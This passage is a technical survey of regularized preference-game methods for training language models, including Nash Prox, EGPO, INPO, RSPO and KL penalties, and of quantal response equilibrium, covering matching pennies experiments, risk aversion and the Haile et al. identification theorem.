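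Their practical version, Nash Prox, uses a slowly moving average of the model's past parameters in place of π_k. They used it to train Gemma-3-4B, with a 2-billion-parameter model judging pairs of answers during training and a separate 27-billion-parameter model as the final judge. Nash Prox beat the starting model in 94.3 per cent of comparisons. It beat Online IPO, which is essentially the same method without the second pull, in 56.3 per cent, with a margin of error of 1.7 points, which suggests that the second pull helped. It beat Online DPO in 53.4 per cent. Online DPO does not try to solve the preference game and diverged in the researchers' small synthetic games, but it beat Online IPO here, so success at finding equilibria in small games was a poor guide to win rates between language models.

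### Looking one step ahead

Extragradient preference optimization (EGPO), from Zhou and colleagues, also targets the regularized equilibrium, but without a second penalty. Each update first takes a trial step from the current policy, using win rates against that policy. It then returns to the current policy and takes the step again, using win rates against the trial policy. In a cycle, the best reply keeps changing as the policy moves. The second step damps the cycling because it responds to an estimate of the next policy instead of the current one.

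With exact win rates and a tabular policy, Zhou and colleagues prove that

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π*, π_0)

so the error shrinks by a constant factor at every step. Random errors in the measured win rates add a floor but do not slow the approach to it. The learning rate η must be below about one over twice the number of answers, however. With 10 answers and τ = 0.1, the bound takes about 146 steps to halve, and for text the permitted learning rate is practically zero.

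Zhou and colleagues get close to the unregularized equilibrium by lowering τ instead of moving the reference. The number of steps their method needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the desired accuracy. MPO has no comparable bound.

EGPO and MPO were also compared on Gemma-2-2B, using the two best checkpoints from 10 epochs of training with each method. EGPO's checkpoints beat the starting model in about 77 per cent of comparisons, and MPO's in 70 to 72 per cent. Against MPO, EGPO won narrowly, with between 50.6 and 53.1 per cent. These results give no sign that moving the reference, as MPO does, is an advantage. The judge was the preference model used in training, so the results do not show which method people would prefer.

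EGPO beats MPO, MPO beats Nash-MD, and Nash-MD beats the starting model, so the results put all four in a consistent order, with no cycle. Zhou and colleagues say that this preference model behaves non-transitively, because MPO beats Nash-MD directly but does slightly worse than Nash-MD against the starting model. But such differences in the margin of victory can arise even when a single score for each answer explains every comparison.

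### Evidence for keeping the original reference

Methods that remove the pull toward the reference find an equilibrium for the learned preference model, which may mispredict people's preferences. If the model's win probabilities are never off by more than 5 percentage points, its unregularized equilibrium wins at least 45 per cent of the time against any rival under people's actual preferences. But this guarantee requires the model to be that accurate on every answer, including kinds of text that no rater saw. Replacing the reference three times at τ = 0.1 also raises the limit on how many times more likely the policy can be to give an answer than the original reference, from 22,000 to about 10¹³.

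Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, distinguish two purposes of a penalty. A penalty for leaving the current policy keeps training stable, while a penalty for leaving the original reference guards against reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the signal that trains it. Their method, INPO, includes both penalties. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline, a Llama-3-8B model trained with INPO had a length-corrected win rate of 42.6 per cent. The same starting model trained with SPPO, a self-play method without a penalty for leaving the original reference, had a rate of 32.8 per cent. The two methods also estimate win rates differently during training, so the penalty may not account for the whole gap.

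Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, ran a more direct test by adding penalties to SPPO's loss and leaving the rest of it unchanged. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback prompts, using a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. Unpenalized SPPO got worse after its third round. Its best score in nine rounds was 29.2 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.4 per cent for the best penalized version after three rounds.

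The researchers tuned the penalties but ran SPPO with its default settings, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the results fit the argument about unreliable preference models. With Llama-3-8B, penalized training using the small preference model did about as well as unpenalized training using one with 8 billion parameters.

### Forward and reverse KL

The penalty in the preference game, KL(π, μ), which machine-learning researchers call the reverse KL divergence, averages over the trained model's answers. The forward version, KL(μ, π), averages over the reference's answers, so it becomes very large when the trained model almost never gives an answer that the reference gives often.

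With a forward penalty, the best reply no longer has the logit form. Setting the derivative of the payoff to the same constant c for every answer gives

π(y) = τ μ(y) / (c − P(y ≻ π'))

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. A bad answer now loses probability much more slowly as τ falls. In the two-answer game with τ = 0.1, A's probability is 59 per cent, compared with 45 per cent under the reverse penalty. But at τ = 0.01, the model still gives B 4.5 per cent of the time, whereas under the reverse penalty it gives B about once in 54 million answers. More generally, at τ = 0.01 a forward penalty never lets an answer's probability fall below about a hundredth of its reference value. That is useful for preserving variety, but it also preserves harmful answers.

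In Tang and colleagues' experiments on Mistral-7B, a stronger forward penalty made answers shorter and lowered the win rate, while a stronger reverse penalty made answers longer and raised the win rate before any correction for length. They therefore combined the two, with a weight of 0.1 on the forward penalty and 0.5 on the reverse. The table shows results after three rounds. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlap, so a lower score means more variety.

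| Penalty | Length-corrected win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.4% | 0.714 |

The combination's answers were still slightly longer than those of unpenalized SPPO, averaging 2,286 characters compared with 2,163. With Llama-3-8B, the forward penalty shortened answers only a little, so the researchers used the reverse penalty alone, which raised the win rate from 38.8 to 43.7 per cent.

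Tang and colleagues suggest that a reference with several common kinds of answer can pass that variety on to the trained model, even though people often associate reverse KL with a narrow range of answers. In the preference game, this can happen when the reference breaks ties between equally good answers, whereas unpenalized training can settle on just one of them by chance.

Tang and colleagues attribute the lower win rate under forward KL to a violated condition in their convergence theorem. The theorem covers many penalties, but only those that curve strongly enough relative to the penalty for leaving the current policy. Forward KL can fail this condition, so training with it may not reach the equilibrium.

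When a designer can solve the game exactly, other penalties share some of reverse KL's statistical advantages. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* proves that if the penalty is strongly convex, the policy's performance loss is proportional to the square of the error in the estimated preferences, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. It also lists reasons to choose other penalties: chi-squared divergence gives stronger protection against exploiting errors, and Tsallis entropy can remove poor answers completely.

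### Greedy methods judged at temperature zero

Training can also keep the pull toward the reference but drop it when choosing an answer. Kang studies greedy training, which repeatedly fits a reward to all the comparisons so far and uses the corresponding KL-regularized policy to collect the next one. The original reference never changes, but Kang judges the result at "temperature zero", using only the answer with the highest fitted reward.

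This makes learning much easier. Wu and colleagues' bound on the total shortfall of the whole randomized policy grows with the number of rounds, but Kang proves that the total shortfall of the top answer stays below a fixed number however long training continues. Early mistakes add to that total, but the fitted reward soon ranks the right answer first, and its small remaining errors then add nothing.

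In a simulation with six possible answers and 200 rounds, the top answer was almost always correct well before round 100, while the policy collecting the data kept randomizing throughout. Kang repeated the simulation at temperatures of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 and found the same pattern.

These results assume that the true reward is one the learner can fit and that the best answer beats every other answer by some minimum amount. The first assumption removes the main reason for the KL penalty, since a reward model that eventually becomes exact has no lasting errors to exploit. If the reward model is flawed, picking the highest-scoring answer out of everything the reference can produce is the most direct way to exploit its errors.

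The rule also loses the benefits of mixing when preferences form a cycle. In the three-answer cycle at τ = 0.1, with a reference that gives A 80 per cent of the time, B has the highest win rate against π*, at 59 per cent, but a model that always answered B would lose to C two thirds of the time.

### Human-regularized play in Diplomacy

Designers of agents for the board game Diplomacy kept a human reference for a different reason. A strategy that works well among copies of itself can fail among people who follow other conventions. Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for territory in Europe but need one another's support to make progress. An equilibrium strategy therefore lacks the guarantee it has in a two-player constant-sum game, where it is safe against any opponent.

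Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, where they trained an agent entirely through self-play on the version of the game without messages between players. The agent was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full game its strategy was incompatible with those of agents trained on human games.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces piKL, an algorithm that searches for moves with high expected payoffs while penalizing departures from a model trained to imitate human moves. Against fixed opponents, piKL's solution has the same form as the best reply in the preference game, with the imitation model as the reference and a penalty weight λ in place of τ. In Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as imitation alone and played much better.

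The reference here keeps the agent's moves within conventions that people understand and helps the agent predict what the other players will do. A preference game has no partners to coordinate with, so neither function is a reason for a language model's designer to keep the penalty.

A later version, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin et al., 2022), models players as having a range of λ values, since some people stick closely to common habits and others calculate more. Bakhtin and colleagues trained agents called Diplodocus by self-play with this penalty and entered two in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games.

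## People playing matching pennies with unequal payoffs

If the rationality parameter λ, the inverse of τ, describes how people respond to payoffs, the same value should fit when the prizes get bigger and the rest of the game stays the same. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, 2000) tested this with four versions of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ.

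### The four games

The row player chooses up or down, and the column player chooses left or right. The row player wins a prize after up-left or down-right, and the column player wins one after up-right or down-left. The loser gets nothing. In ordinary matching pennies the prizes are equal, but here the row player's prize for up-left is four or nine times the prize for down-right.

In each of the experiment's eight sessions, 12 Caltech students played two of the games, for 50 rounds each, against randomly chosen opponents. They played Game A in six sessions, Games B and C in four each, and Game D in two, which makes 4,800 pairs of choices. The table gives the prizes in cents and the choice frequencies that Friedman (2022) reports from the same data in *Stochastic Equilibria*.

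| Game | Row's prize, up-left | Row's prize, down-right | Column's prize | Left, Nash | Left, observed | Up, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 24.1% | 64.3% |
| B | 90 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 24.4% | 63.0% |
| C | 360 | 40 | 40 | 10% | 25.7% | 59.4% |
| D | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 32.8% | 55.0% |

In the Nash equilibrium, each player mixes so that the other has no reason to prefer either action. The row player's prizes therefore determine how often the column player goes left. In Game A, if the column player goes left with probability q, up pays 90q cents on average and down pays 10(1 − q), so the two are equal when q = 0.1. The column player's two prizes are the same, so the row player has to choose up half the time in all four games. Raising the prize for up-left from 40 to 90 cents should change only how often the column player goes left.

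People did not play the Nash equilibrium. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reports that row players chose up more than half the time in 15 of the 16 blocks of 50 rounds, and column players chose left more often than in the Nash equilibrium in all 16. Row players also chose up more often in Game A than in Game D. However, only two sessions played Game D, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.11) when Friedman allows for one person's 50 choices not being independent. Adding an earlier experiment by Jack Ochs gives better evidence that a larger prize attracts people. He used prizes of 1, 4 and 9 and found that players chose up more often as its prize rose.

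### The logit equilibrium of Game A

A little noise in column players' choices is enough to explain why row players favor up. Going left by mistake costs a column player little, so it happens more than 10 per cent of the time. The more often column players go left, the more profitable up becomes. They went left 24 per cent of the time, and at that rate up earned an average of 22 cents and down about 8 cents.

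To solve for the equilibrium, let p be the probability of up and measure payoffs in units of ten cents. Up then pays 9q and down pays 1 − q, a difference of 10q − 1. Left pays the column player 1 − p and right pays p, a difference of 1 − 2p. The logit equilibrium is the solution of

p = σ(λ(10q − 1))

q = σ(λ(1 − 2p))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. The equations have no closed-form solution, but a spreadsheet can solve them.

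| λ | Up (p) | Left (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 5.4 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Observed | 0.64 | 0.24 |

As λ increases, the probability that the row player chooses up rises to about 90 per cent near λ = 1.2 and then falls back to a half. At low λ, the column player chooses left almost half the time, so up is worth about nine times as much as down. Even a row player who responds weakly to payoffs will then usually choose up. As λ increases, the column player chooses left less often and the advantage of up shrinks.

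The row player must choose up more than half the time at every positive λ. If the row player chose up half the time or less, the column player would choose left at least half the time. Up would then pay far more than down, so the row player would choose it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning puts q between 0.1 and 0.5. These limits hold for any noise that affects both actions equally. Together they rule out 80 per cent of the possible pairs of frequencies, and the observed pair falls within them.

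The logit formula is more specific and fits less well, because no single λ gives both observed frequencies. Matching the observed frequency of left requires a λ of about 1.5, at which row players would choose up 89 per cent of the time. Matching the observed frequency of up requires a λ of about 8, at which column players would choose left too rarely (11 per cent), or about 0.15, at which they would choose it far too often (49 per cent). The row players favored the large prize, but much less than the formula predicts from the column players' noise.

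### One λ for every game

In the logit formula, λ only multiplies payoffs, so quadrupling every prize has the same effect as quadrupling λ. Game B is Game A with only the column player's prizes quadrupled, and Game C is Game A with every prize quadrupled. All three games have the same Nash equilibrium. If λ is a fixed trait of the players, one value should fit all three games, and behavior should move toward the Nash equilibrium as the stakes rise.

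McKelvey and colleagues estimated λ at 5.38 in Game A, 0.75 in Game B, 1.97 in Game C and 7.33 in Game D. Friedman's refit gives nearly the same values, and a λ of 4.50 when a single value is fitted to all the games. A statistical test rejects the single value (p < 0.001). That test overstates the evidence because it treats every choice as independent, but Friedman reached the same conclusions after discarding a large part of the data.

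At λ = 4.5, the equations predict that row players choose up 72 per cent of the time in Game A and 56 per cent in Games B and C. The observed rate fell less, from 64 per cent in Game A to 63 in Game B and 59 in Game C. The equations also predict that column players choose left 10 to 12 per cent of the time in all three games, less than half as often as they did.

None of the four effects of payoff size that McKelvey and colleagues tested was significant. Friedman shows that the logit formula, like any quantal response rule that ignores a constant added to all payoffs, predicts five differences among Games A, B and C. Only one of the five went in the predicted direction, and its p-value was 0.41. Failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than clearly finding that there is none, particularly with a few dozen players per game, but a drop of 16 percentage points between Games A and B would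 have been hard to miss.

The estimates of λ vary partly because the payoffs differ in scale. Behavior in Games A and C was nearly the same, so λ has to be much smaller in Game C, where the prizes are larger. If behavior had been identical, λ in Game C would have been a quarter of its value in Game A, or about 1.35. The rest of the variation comes from the formula's poor fit. In Game A, no value of λ matches both players, and the best estimate fits the row players fairly well and the column players badly. In Game B, a much lower λ nearly matches both.

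A cruder model fitted better than the logit equilibrium in every game except B. In this model, people play the Nash equilibrium with some fixed probability and otherwise pick at random. For Game A, setting that probability to 65 per cent reproduces the column players' 24 per cent. But the model always predicts that row players choose up exactly half the time, so it cannot explain why they favored the large prize. It still fits better overall because the logit equilibrium's predictions for the column players are so far off.

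### Larger stakes, less reliable choices

The observed frequencies pose a more basic problem for a common λ. We can use each side's frequencies to calculate the other side's average gain from choosing its better action.

| Game | Row's gain from up | Chose up | Column's gain from right | Chose right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.1 cents | 64% | 2.9 cents | 76% |
| B | 14.4 cents | 63% | 10.4 cents | 76% |
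| C | 62.8 cents | 59% | 7.5 cents | 74% |
| D | 6.4 cents | 55% | 1.0 cent | 67% |

In every game, the row players had more to gain than the column players but chose the better action less often. A logit rule with the same λ for both predicts that the players with more to gain choose the better action more often. In Game A, the row players stood to gain 14 cents and responded as if λ were about 0.4, while the column players stood to gain 3 cents and responded as if λ were about 4. Any explanation has to either give less weight to the row players' large prize or drop the assumption that people know how their opponents behave.

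### Different people, different λ

McKelvey and colleagues let λ vary from person to person, and this version fitted significantly better. In this version, each player believes that everyone else shares their λ, according to *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008). A person with λ = 8 therefore plays the logit equilibrium for λ = 8, whatever λ the others have, and the group's behavior is an average of several such equilibria.

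Averaging over people with different values of λ can produce combinations of choice frequencies that no single λ can. Suppose that in Game A 65 per cent of people have λ = 8 and the rest have λ = 0.15. Both types choose up about 64 per cent of the time, but the more responsive type, with λ = 8, chooses left 11 per cent of the time and the other type 49 per cent. The average for left is 24 per cent, so this invented population matches both observed figures.

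This result depends on the mistaken beliefs. If everyone knew the true frequencies, each person, whatever their λ, would choose up as row player in Game A at least as reliably as right as column player, because the row player has more money at stake. Averaging over people cannot reverse that order, so no mix of λ values shared by the two roles could produce 64 per cent for up and 76 per cent for right. The same is true of the other three games.

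Rogers and colleagues found a similar contrast in 17 other games, which 74 students at Caltech and UCLA played once each. In the model where players have correct beliefs, letting λ vary did not significantly improve the fit in any single game. With all the games pooled, the improvement was statistically significant but less than 0.5% of the log-likelihood. A model with an extra parameter, in which players underestimate how responsive others are, fitted better than the standard model in 15 of the 17 games.

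One of those games was a version of matching pennies with a prize of 50 points for up-left, in which the down and right actions each appeared twice. As one would expect, 78 per cent of row players chose up. But 71 per cent of column players chose left, which loses to up. Given what the row players did, left was worth 12 points on average and right 18. In a quantal response equilibrium, nobody chooses a worse action more often than a better one, so noisy choices cannot explain why most column players chose left. They evidently did not anticipate how attractive the large prize would be to row players. They had no chance to learn from earlier rounds, unlike the students who played each game 50 times.

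### The explanation from risk aversion

Goeree and colleagues keep a single λ and the assumption that players' beliefs are correct, but replace money with utility. They give a prize of x cents a utility of x^(1−r), where r = 0 means a person cares only about the average payoff and a higher r means more aversion to risk. They estimate r = 0.43 for the four games, with a standard error of 0.02. At that value, 90 cents has 3.5 times the utility of 10 cents, instead of nine times.

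Risk aversion changes the column player's Nash equilibrium strategy. The row player is now indifferent when 3.5q = 1 − q, so q is 22 per cent in Games A to C, and a similar calculation gives 31 per cent in Game D. These are close to the observed 24, 24, 26 and 33 per cent. Risk aversion also removes the puzzle about stakes, because in utility terms the column players have more at stake than the row players in all four games.

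With risk aversion alone, row players would still choose up half the time in equilibrium, because the column player's two prizes remain equal, so the rest of the explanation has to be noise. With r = 0.43 and λ = 4, taking the utility of ten cents as the unit, row players in the logit equilibrium choose up 64 per cent of the time in Game A, 57 per cent in Games B and C, and 58 per cent in Game D. Column players choose left 25, 24, 23 and 34 per cent of the time in Games A to D. All eight figures are within seven percentage points of what people did, whereas the single-λ model without risk aversion is off by up to 16.

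Between Games B and C, the row player's prizes become four times as large. The larger prizes make row players respond more sharply, but the predicted frequency of up hardly changes. Goeree and colleagues emphasize this case. Between Games A and B, however, the frequency of up falls by seven points in the calculation above but by only one point in the data.

An extra parameter nearly always improves a fit, so Goeree and colleagues looked for independent evidence of risk aversion. They designed a fifth game in which each player chooses between a safe action, paying 160 or 200 cents, and a risky one, paying 10 or 370. They proved that without risk aversion the column player takes the risky action at least half the time in any quantal response equilibrium, whatever the amount of noise. In ten rounds with 68 students, column players took the risky action only 35 per cent of the time, and the safe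 action was more common in all six sessions. This game gave an estimate of 0.44 for r. The same students also chose between pairs of lotteries with no opponent, and those choices gave an estimate of 0.31.

Ochs's data also gave an estimate of 0.42 for r, which is harder to interpret. Ochs paid people in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, and each extra ticket adds the same amount to the chance of winning. In theory, this makes everyone neutral toward risk in tickets. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the procedure failed. People may also give less than proportional weight to large numbers in a payoff table, in which case r measures this habit as well as a dislike of risk. Either way, a person's r cannot be the same at all stakes. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, found that people became more averse to risk when real prizes were 20 to 90 times larger, but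 not when the large prizes were hypothetical.

The amount of noise varied much more than r did. Goeree and colleagues measure it by μ, the inverse of λ, and estimate it at 0.010 for Ochs's games, 0.150 for the game with safe and risky actions, and 0.042 for Games A to D. They suspect that the estimates differ because of differences in payoff scales, subjects and procedures. In their 2018 introduction to the subject, they say there is no reason to expect a λ that fits one experiment to fit another with different people and a different method of payment.

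### Noise in beliefs instead of choices

Friedman proposes instead that players always choose the best action given their beliefs about the opponent, but that those beliefs vary randomly around the truth. A row player in Game A chooses up whenever they believe the opponent's chance of playing left is above 10 per cent. Multiplying all the prizes by four does not change that threshold, so the size of the stakes has no effect in this model.

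Friedman proves that noisy beliefs and noisy choices can produce exactly the same set of outcomes in any one game of this kind if neither is given a specific formula, so only comparisons between games can distinguish them. Across Games A to D, a model with one level of noise in beliefs fitted about as well as one with a separate level for each game (p = 0.55). The single-level model also fitted better than the logit equilibrium. When Friedman added risk aversion to both, it still fitted better, but by much less.

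Other researchers have found that stakes affect play in bargaining games and in games that people can solve by reasoning back from the last move, mostly when the stakes differed greatly. Friedman does not claim that stakes never matter. Friedman also proves that any quantal response rule that depends only on differences between payoffs, including the logit rule, is sensitive to the scale of those payoffs unless it ignores them altogether.

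### The units of the temperature

In the regularized equilibrium, τ has meaning only relative to the units of the payoff. If a designer scored each comparison as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, every payoff difference between answers would double, and τ would have to double too to keep the same policy. Preference games normally avoid this problem because their payoff is a probability, so τ refers to the same units in each game, whereas a λ of 5 could refer to cents, dollars or lottery tickets.

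The differences between answers still vary from prompt to prompt. In the earlier two-answer game, the reference gives A 10 per cent of the time. With τ = 0.1, on a prompt where 95 per cent of people prefer A, the equilibrium gives A 91 per cent of the time and is 1.8 nats from the reference. On a prompt where 55 per cent prefer A, it gives A only 15 per cent of the time and is 0.015 nats away. The same τ therefore keeps the model much closer to the reference where people are divided than where they agree.

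A designer could remove this difference by lowering τ on divided prompts. If τ were 0.011, the equilibrium would give A 91 per cent of the time on the second prompt. The policy would then resemble the column players in Games A and B, who chose right equally often whether the prize was 10 cents or 40. But if the preference model's figure for A were 55 per cent when the true figure was 45, the policy would nearly always give A, the answer that most people like less. With one τ for all prompts, it would still mostly give B.

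Careless raters change the scale in the same way as smaller prizes do. Suppose half of the raters choose by tossing a coin. This halves every difference in win rate, so the equilibrium is the same as careful raters would produce at twice the temperature. In the earlier example with a 70 per cent preference for A, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 would give A 23 per cent of the time instead of 45. A τ that works well with one group of raters may therefore be too high for a less careful group, even if the two groups have the same tastes.

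A large winning margin in a preference cycle can attract play much as a large prize does in matching pennies. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer A to C, but only 60 per cent prefer B to A and 60 per cent prefer C to B. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy gives A and C a sixth of the time each and B two thirds of the time. A's large margin over C makes C rare, which helps B because B loses only to C. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the policy gives A 39 per cent of the time, B 48 per cent and C 13 per cent. A's share is more than twice what it is without the penalty. The policy still gives C more often than A's large advantage would seem to justify, for the same reason that the column players kept going left.

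## The proof that quantal response can fit any behavior

The matching pennies data could count against the logit equilibrium because the logit formula allows only one form of noise. McKelvey and Palfrey's original definition of quantal response equilibrium allows many more. Each player adds a random disturbance to the expected payoff of every action and picks the action with the highest total. The disturbances must average zero for each action, but the definition doesn't otherwise restrict their distribution. Haile and colleagues proved in the *American Economic Review* in 2008 that, without further restrictions, the definition can fit any behavior.

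### The theorem and its proof

By the theorem, in every finite game where players choose simultaneously, any pattern of play that gives each action positive probability is a QRE for some distribution of disturbances. This remains true if the disturbances must be independent across a player's actions, or if they must instead have the same distribution for every action. The usual assumption of independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) disturbances imposes both restrictions, and it does rule out some behavior.

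The proof starts with one player and two actions. Goeree and colleagues give a version in which one action has a payoff of 1 and the other a payoff of 2. Suppose we want the player to choose the worse action 90 per cent of the time.

With independent disturbances, let the better action's disturbance always be 0, and let the worse action's be 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so that it averages zero. The worse action is then worth 3 to the player with probability 0.9, which is more than the better action is worth, and −17 with probability 0.1, which is less.

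Even if both disturbances have the same distribution, the worse action can be chosen most of the time. In this example, its payoff is 1 lower, and a number ξ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 20. The better action's disturbance is ξ − 10. The worse action's disturbance is ξ − 8, or ξ − 28 when ξ exceeds 18. Both disturbances are uniform between −10 and 10, so they average zero. But the worse action's disturbance is 2 higher whenever ξ is below 18, which is 90 per cent of the time, and that outweighs its disadvantage of 1.

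A game is no harder to fit, because the pattern we want to fit includes what the other players do, and that determines each player's expected payoffs. Take Game A of the matching pennies experiment, and suppose row players choose up only 10 per cent of the time while column players choose left half the time. Up then pays 45 cents on average and down pays 5. If down's disturbance is 80 cents with probability 0.9 and −720 cents with probability 0.1, the row player chooses down 90 per cent of the time. The column player earns 9 cents on average from left and 1 cent from right, so a disturbance on right that is equally likely to be plus or minus 16 cents produces an even split. Each player's choices match the other's beliefs, so the pattern is a QRE.

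For three or more actions, Haile and colleagues give the disturbances very different sizes. Suppose the target is 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The first action's disturbance is so large that the player chooses that action exactly when the disturbance is positive. Otherwise, the second action's disturbance decides between the remaining two in the same way. If the first disturbance is positive half the time and the second 60 per cent of the time, the player chooses the three actions in the target proportions.

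A good fit to one game is therefore no evidence for QRE unless the researcher has restricted the disturbances. Haile and colleagues also point out that a researcher who didn't know the payoffs could learn nothing about them from behavior in a single game, because every set of payoffs is compatible with every pattern of play.

### What the logit formula rules out

Nearly all applications use the logit formula, whose only free parameter is λ. As λ varies, the logit equilibria of a game generally form a curve, along which one probability determines the others. Two players with three actions each have four free probabilities between them, so the curve covers a very small part of their possible behavior.

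How much the formula rules out in practice depends on the game. Haile and colleagues illustrate this with a game from McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player's payoffs are the negatives of these.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 15 | 0 | −2 |
| Middle | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| Bottom | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the players always choose bottom and right. Middle is a bad choice if there is any real chance of center, because it then risks losing 15. Solving the logit equations with the same λ for both players gives these frequencies for the row player:

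| λ | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 3% | 65% |
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% | 93% |

Once λ is high enough to make middle rare, varying λ can produce almost any division between top and bottom, as long as bottom is more common. Many other noise distributions also make middle rare and bottom more common than top. If people in a laboratory avoid middle, the logit equilibrium will therefore fit well, but the fit is little evidence about the logit formula. Haile and colleagues recommend computing the whole range of possible equilibria before interpreting a fit. In Game A of matching pennies, by contrast, the curve missed the data.

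### Tests that compare games

Haile and colleagues propose testing QRE by comparing behavior across related games, with each test relying on an assumption about what stays the same between them. They do not conclude that QRE is wrong or untestable.

One test assumes that changing the payoffs leaves the distribution of disturbances unchanged. Suppose a player's three actions have expected payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 in one game and 5, 6 and 2 in another, given how the opponents actually played. The middle action's probability cannot fall because its payoff rose the most, and the first action's probability cannot rise because its payoff rose the least, while the last action's probability could rise or fall. This test works with any disturbances, including correlated ones, but its assumption fails if people make larger errors when more money is at stake.

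Another test removes actions and keeps the payoffs of the rest. It assumes only that the disturbances for the remaining actions stay the same. Removing an action then can't make a player choose any other action less often. A less obvious restriction comes from comparing pairs. Suppose a player picks action 3 over action 2 in 70 per cent of cases when only those two are available, and over action 1 in 60 per cent of cases. QRE then implies that the player will choose action 3 at least 30 per cent of the time when all three are available, so a rate of 20 per cent would contradict it. With three actions, running the full game and each of the three pairs gives nine restrictions in total.

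Opponents may react when a player loses an action, which changes the payoffs of that player's remaining actions. To avoid this, Haile and colleagues suggest games in which the opponents' payoffs do not depend on that player, or in which that player moves before a single opponent. In the sequential game, the opponent's reply to each remaining action should stay the same.

### The reply from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey

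In 2005, Goeree and colleagues responded to an early draft of the theorem. They accepted the result and argued that it made sensible restrictions necessary. Their *regular* QRE leaves out the disturbances and puts four conditions directly on the rule that turns expected payoffs into choice probabilities. Every action has positive probability (interiority). Probabilities change smoothly with payoffs (continuity). Raising one action's payoff with the others fixed makes that action more likely (responsiveness). An action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff (monotonicity).

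Within a single game, most of the restrictions on behavior come from monotonicity. Goeree and colleagues consider a version of matching pennies in which a win pays 1 and a loss pays −1, except that the row player receives 9 for up-left. In any regular QRE of this game, the row player chooses up at least half the time and the column player chooses left between one sixth and one half of the time. Only a sixth of the possible combinations of choice frequencies meet these conditions. If up-left pays 0 instead, the row player chooses up at most half the time and the column player chooses left between one half and two thirds of the time. Only an even split by both players is possible in both versions, even if the noise differs between them.

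I.i.d. disturbances always satisfy monotonicity, and so do *interchangeable* ones, whose joint distribution stays the same when we swap the actions' labels. Without this symmetry, even independent normal disturbances can violate monotonicity. Goeree and colleagues give an example with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, where the disturbance has a variance of 10 for the worst action and 0.01 for each of the others. The player chooses the worst action about 26 per cent of the time and the middle one almost never. (They put the worst action's share at about a half, but that would require a much larger variance.) They knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

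In their 2018 introduction, the same researchers call the critique irrelevant in practice because almost all applications assume i.i.d. disturbances and usually apply one model to several treatments. They also concede that a single treatment may reveal little. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player always earns more by defecting, QRE with i.i.d. disturbances can explain any cooperation rate below one half.

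Goeree and colleagues say that most of the papers in question used the same error distribution for every treatment, but Haile and colleagues say that researchers typically estimated a new λ for each one. Using several treatments helps only if one λ fits them all, and Haile and colleagues list several studies in which it did not. They add that responsiveness restricts behavior across games only if the rule linking payoffs to choices stays the same when the game changes.

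The theorem shows that the general definition has no testable content in a single game, and the reply shows that mild restrictions restore some. Neither result shows that the logit formula describes people correctly. Velez and Brown (2019) showed in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* that regular QRE also allows behavior that hidden payoffs cannot produce under monotonicity. Suppose the best of three actions beats the middle one by more than the middle one beats the worst. Any fixed distribution of hidden payoffs that always satisfies monotonicity then gives the middle action at most a third of the choices. If people choose the worst, middle and best actions 3, 35 and 62 per cent of the time, they choose better actions more often, but no such distribution can generate these frequencies because the middle action's share exceeds a third. With three or more actions, a researcher who rejects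 every such distribution has therefore not rejected the idea that people choose better actions more often.

### An argument for the logit formula

*Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) gives a different answer to the criticism that QRE is too permissive. It assumes that people may treat unrelated games separately, which it calls bracketing. If someone plays two games at once and the payoffs add up, then choosing independently in each must be one possible solution of the combined game. The paper also assumes that players never choose an action more often than one with a higher expected payoff, and that the theory treats all players alike. Under these assumptions, either every solution is a Nash equilibrium or every solution is a logit QRE with the same λ in every game.

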